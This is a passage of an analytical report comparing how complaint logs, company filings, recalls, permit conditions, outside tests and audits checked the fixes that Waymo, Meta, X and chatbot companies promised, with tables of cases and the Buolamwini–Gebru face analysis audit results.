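According to Character.AI, the buyer is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" that the company has upheld. The commitment may be sincere, and the buyer has good commercial reasons to avoid lawsuits like those that helped ruin the previous owner. But the statement omits the ban, and the families who sued would dispute that the standards were high. No minors' accounts will transfer, so the buyer will have to decide almost immediately whether to let teenagers open new ones and what they may do with them.

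Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month. The judge could make the ban on open-ended chat and the exclusion of minors' data conditions of the sale, which would give the attorneys general a court order to enforce. Without those conditions, the new owner could reopen the characters to teenagers in January without breaking any specific promise it had made.

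## How complaint logs, company reports, audits and permit conditions compare

If the judge makes Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for teenagers a condition of the sale, a court order will require the new owner to keep it. Few of the promises in these eight cases were backed by a court order or anything similar.

| Case | Promise | Specific enough to fail? | Evidence of delivery | Evidence on the harm | Who held the data | Consequence of failure |
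|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco fire scenes, 2022–2024 | Cruise and Waymo: better software and training | No, apart from Cruise's fleet cut | Good for the fleet cut; otherwise the companies' word | Incidents fell, mostly because Cruise stopped running | The companies; the fire department had its forms | None for the fixes |
| San Francisco blackout | Waymo: cross dark junctions with less help, keep a line open, add staff | Partly | Waymo's word; the city supports the claim about the line | No comparable outage since | Waymo | None stated |
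| Austin ambulances | Waymo: geofences that match the city's request | Size and duration, but no deadline | Waymo's word | Too few reports to tell | Waymo | None stated |
| School buses | Waymo: stay stopped for school buses | The recall, yes; the assurance to Austin, barely | Strong | Violations fell, then continued until at least March 2026 | Waymo and NHTSA; Austin ISD had camera footage | NHTSA can press for another remedy |
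| Freeway closures | Waymo: keep out of closed lanes | No failure rate | Unclear | Came back in autumn 2026 | Waymo; the DMV can demand it | Loss of California's freeways |
| Housing advertisements | Meta: keep audiences within set limits | Yes | Strong | Skew fell; effect on finding homes unknown | Meta; its reviewer saw totals | Court enforcement until June 2026 |
| Grok | X: no real people in revealing clothing in public posts | Yes, for public posts | Good for public posts | Private requests still worked in late January | xAI, though anyone could test | Dutch penalties of up to €10 million |
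| Chatbots and teenagers | Parental controls, age checks, an end to open-ended chat | The features, yes; safer replies, no | Good for the features | Unknown | The companies | None tied to the promises |

In every case the operator delivered something, but evidence that the harm fell as a result is much rarer. That evidence is good for Meta's advertisements, and decent for Waymo's first school bus update and for Grok's public posts. Although Meta negotiated its targets, Waymo defended its record and xAI insulted the reporters who asked, in all three cases people outside the company could see the outcome by buying advertisements, checking bus cameras or reading Grok's replies.

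These eight cases aren't a fair sample of promises about AI. Each became public because something had gone wrong. Five involve Waymo, partly because road safety regulators publish documents about it, while nobody requires similar documents from chatbot companies.

### Complaint logs and company reports

A complaint log is most useful for getting the attention of someone with more power. NHTSA recorded that media reports prompted its first school bus investigation. Five weeks later, Topka's email to Waymo cited the 19 violations Austin ISD had documented. California's DMV knew about stalled robotaxis only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

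The main weakness of a complaint log is that it doesn't measure exposure, meaning how much the robotaxis drove, because people don't call the city about cars that behaved well. The steady flow of reports in Austin after the March 2026 shooting therefore couldn't show whether the cars had improved.

Complaint logs also miss incidents that nobody reports. When California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, news coverage described three cars in a closed section of Highway 101 and another that tried to pass a police traffic break. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

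Only Waymo could supply that list. It averages about two incidents a week, which few people would have guessed from the phrase "largely isolated incidents" that Potter had quoted. A legal filing is usually a better source than a press statement, because a company can be penalized for leaving something out of a filing, as Cruise was.

Even in a filing, the operator largely decides what to count and which numbers to include. In its school bus recall report, Waymo cites "an analysis of increased rates of events" in which its cars passed stopped buses, so its engineers had evidently calculated those rates, but the report doesn't include them. Waymo instead told the press that the new software had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). The school district could have judged the improvement for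 itself if Waymo had published the rates from before and after the update.

California now defines some of these numbers. For each immobilised car, the company must report how many minutes it was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars in its fleet were stuck at the same time, all of which would have been useful to San Francisco's fire department in 2023.

Under the DMV's definition, a car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops during the San Francisco blackout, the car eventually drove on by itself. If the DMV applies the definition as written, another night like that would produce about 60 reports and leave out more than 1,500 stops, so the blackout would look like a minor problem even if Waymo followed the rule perfectly.

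### Recall reviews and permit conditions

A recall query can obtain data that a company is reluctant to share. But it starts from the defect the company declared, and the public may experience several defects as one problem. For example, Waymo's school bus recall didn't cover wrong answers from remote workers, even though those answers put a child crossing the road in the same danger.

Something similar may be happening on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a June 2026 recall of nearly 3,900 cars over failures to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. In November Waymo filed another recall, of 4,488 cars, over closed freeway lanes. The technical causes may well differ, but if every recurrence leads to a new recall, a company can complete each remedy while its cars keep driving into construction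 zones.

Permit conditions work faster than recall reviews, and they work better when the regulator has mild penalties as well as severe ones. Few officials would shut down a whole service because one car blocked a fire engine, but until April 2026 the DMV's only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a permit. The California State Assembly names only two driverless car companies that the DMV had acted against, Cruise and Pony.AI.

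A permit review can leave out a harm because another agency is responsible for it. In early 2026, San Diego's public transport agency protested against Waymo's plan to expand. It feared that the cars could block streets and trolley tracks, and pointed to the San Francisco blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission's staff ruled that the protest was outside the scope of their review because road safety was the DMV's responsibility, and they approved the expansion in August.

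The DMV had given its own approval on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout, so neither agency had to decide whether Waymo had fixed the problem before its cars went to more cities. The CPUC's staff did ask Waymo in May how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams and its messages to passengers. Those descriptions don't show how the cars will behave when San Diego's traffic lights go out.

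Police notices have a smaller gap of the same kind. The Assembly's paper points out that when the company has to forward a notice to the DMV, it isn't clear how the police could check that the DMV received it.

### Outside tests

An outside test avoids most of these problems because the tester observes the outcome directly and needs little or no cooperation from the operator. Outside tests provided the best evidence in the Meta and Grok cases. They don't work for anything the tester can't safely or legally reproduce, such as sexual images of children or a citywide blackout.

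Outside tests also go out of date, as Reuters' test of Grok has, and nobody is obliged to repeat them. A newspaper has little reason to have a reporter spend a week confirming that a problem has gone away, so an operator whose fix works may never get public credit for it.

### What TÜV SÜD assessed at Waymo

An audit can examine outcomes or activities. Guidehouse examined an outcome when it recalculated how far the audiences of Meta's housing advertisements differed from the people eligible to see them. In 2024 the certification company TÜV SÜD assessed Waymo's first responder programme, which is mostly a set of activities. The programme included a guide for emergency crews, dating from 2018, and training that had reached more than 15,000 people from over 75 agencies.

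TÜV SÜD compared the programme with AVSC-I-01-2024, best-practice guidelines from the engineering body SAE, and concluded that it was consistent with them. TÜV SÜD also took part in the closed-course tests of how the cars responded to officers. Waymo's announcement of the results includes no figures from public roads, such as how often a car blocked a fire engine or how long the crew waited.

Waymo almost certainly paid for the assessment, since companies normally buy their own certification, but the announcement doesn't say. Waymo also said it had spent years "informing industry best practices", so it may have helped to shape the guidelines it then met. That is common in a young industry, where few people outside the companies know enough to write guidelines. A fire chief would have had more reason to trust an assessor that the fire department had helped to choose, just as the Justice Department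 had to approve Meta's reviewer.

A fire department may learn little about the cars from an assessment like this, even if it is accurate. If Waymo's fleet tripled and its cars blocked three times as many engines, the guide and the training would be just as good as before. To measure outcomes, someone would have to count how often a Waymo got in the way at a sample of real emergencies, as Austin could do with its geofence emails.

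In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had also audited its remote assistance programme. The auditors reviewed training and working practices, watched the operation for several days, and confirmed that it followed an industry guideline. But the next month, requests from cars at junctions where the traffic lights were out overwhelmed the programme, and in January a remote worker gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

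The audit may have been right about everything it examined. Well-trained staff who follow good procedures can still be too few to handle a blackout, and any worker can make a mistake. The auditors could have tested staffing levels by asking Waymo to simulate several hundred cars requesting help within ten minutes. They could also have shown the workers recorded scenes with known answers and published the error rate.

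Waymo has since had to file a separate recall over hand signals, which the 2024 tests covered. It filed the recall on 19 November 2026 so that its cars would respond better to police and emergency crews directing traffic at junctions, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, the officer was then briefly obstructed, and there was a collision. The company had finished updating its cars on 6 November. If TÜV SÜD had published the situations it tested, a police department could have checked whether they included one like this.

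### A public audit of face analysis software

A much older example shows what an audit can do when it measures outcomes and is later repeated. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products, from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (Face++), that classify faces as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. All three products misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men.

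The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 without naming them in the paper, then published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results. Microsoft and Megvii each took just over six months.

Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs, adding Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit hadn't named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). In the table, the gap is the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

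| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

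These error rates are too old to describe the products of 2026, but the audit's design is still a good model. The auditors recorded a baseline before the fix, repeated the same test afterwards, and did not give the companies the photographs between tests. They also named several competitors at once, so none of them could treat it as an industry-wide problem that nobody needed to be the first to fix.

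The results are strong evidence that the three named products improved, but weaker evidence that naming them caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The speed of the new releases suggests the audit mattered, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to it when they announced their updates.

IBM also published its own test, modelled on the audit. It reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM counted only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence. This is a legitimate measure if customers ignore less confident answers, but it made the same product's error rate look almost five times lower.

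*Saving Face*, a later retest published in 2020, used a different set of faces and covered more than one task. Amazon and Microsoft had both updated their software after public audits of gender classification, and their gaps between groups were smallest on that task. The paper suggests that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors publicly test. Gender classification may simply be easier than the other tasks, but Meta also had better results for housing ads than for job and credit ads, which fits the same pattern.

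### What a promise needs on record

Most of the arguments over these fixes began with something nobody had written down at the start. To make a promise checkable, an operator would need to put on record at least a defined harm, a baseline, exposure data, a delivery date, a named outside checker, a review date and a stated consequence.

Waymo's November 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes is a good test case because the company is still working on the remedy and could add whatever is missing from its promise. Waymo said the recall was meant "to strengthen how the Waymo Driver navigates closed freeway lanes", a goal so broad that almost any change to the software would meet it.

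| Item | On record in early December 2026 | What Waymo could add |
|---|---|---|
| Defined harm | A car enters a closed freeway lane and keeps driving | Whether three cars in one closure count as one incident or three |
| Baseline | 11 incidents from 1 October to 9 November | The software version each car was running |
| Exposure | Nothing public | The number of closed lanes the cars met in the same period |
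| Delivery date | None | The day the last car receives the remedy |
| Outside checker | The DMV, for California only | A checker for Arizona, Texas and Florida |
| Review date | None | 90 days after freeway rides resume, and again after a year |
| Consequence | No driverless freeway trips in California until the DMV is satisfied | The failure rate at which it would stop freeway rides again, in every state |

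Waymo has come closer to a checkable promise here than it did after the blackout, mostly because federal and state rules required it. The most important missing figure is exposure, meaning how many closed lanes its cars met. If they met 2,000 in those 40 days (an invented figure), the baseline would be 11 incidents in 2,000, or 0.55%. By the 3/n rule, about 550 closed lanes without an incident would rule out the old rate, and about 1,100 would show that the rate had at least halved.

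The baseline and the exposure data are also the hardest items to add later. A regulator can name a checker or set a review date at any time, but a city that didn't count its emergencies in the months before a fix can't count them afterward. Waymo may be able to reconstruct both the baseline and the exposure data from its cars' records, but a fire department usually can't reconstruct either from its own.

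Some promises need much less than this, such as Waymo's promise to San Francisco to keep a telephone line open.

### What this would cost operators

Operators most often object that the information is confidential. Waymo said this about the number of stops during the blackout, but nothing suggests that a competitor gained when Waymo later published the figure. Most of the seven items can be reported as totals, which don't reveal riders' journeys or how to unlock a car.

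A stronger objection is that a company that publishes its failures will look worse than rivals that publish nothing. If Waymo reported 11 incidents and a competitor reported none, the competitor might have safer cars or might not be counting incidents. Regulators can solve this by requiring every company to report the same measures, much as the face analysis audit tested several companies' systems on the same photographs.

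Gaming is a more serious problem, because any target gives a company a reason to improve the number by the easiest method. IBM's confidence threshold shows how much a definition can change a result, whatever IBM's motive was. Checkers can make gaming harder by keeping part of a test secret and by publishing a second number that would get worse if the company cheated. For example, a Waymo that stopped at every traffic cone would never enter a closed lane, but it would make more unexpected stops on the freeway.

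It also matters whether people would still be protected if a company met its target without fixing the problem. If Waymo did so by routing its cars away from roadworks, the change would show up in the exposure data, and road crews would be safe anyway. Teenagers would be no safer if Character.AI met a target for blocked messages while its characters still said the same things in other words.

Strict checking could make operators less candid, and this is its hardest drawback to dismiss. When Waymo announced its school bus recall, it spoke of "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Eleven months later that recall was the subject of a federal query. Virginia is suing over X's statements that it had restricted Grok. A cautious lawyer could conclude from both cases that a company is safest if it makes only vague promises and doesn't look for faults.

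Operators already make many vague promises without strict checking, so strict checking would reduce candour less than this suggests. Concealing problems has also hurt companies more than admitting them. Cruise lost its California permits after claims that it had paused a video of its October 2023 crash before the part where the car dragged the victim. Still, the worry is a good reason to punish operators less for missing a target than for hiding that they missed it.

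Meta's settlement gave the company a chance to explain a missed target and correct it before the government could go to the judge. A robotaxi regulator could copy this for most failures, as long as it kept the power to take cars off the road immediately when someone might be killed in the meantime.
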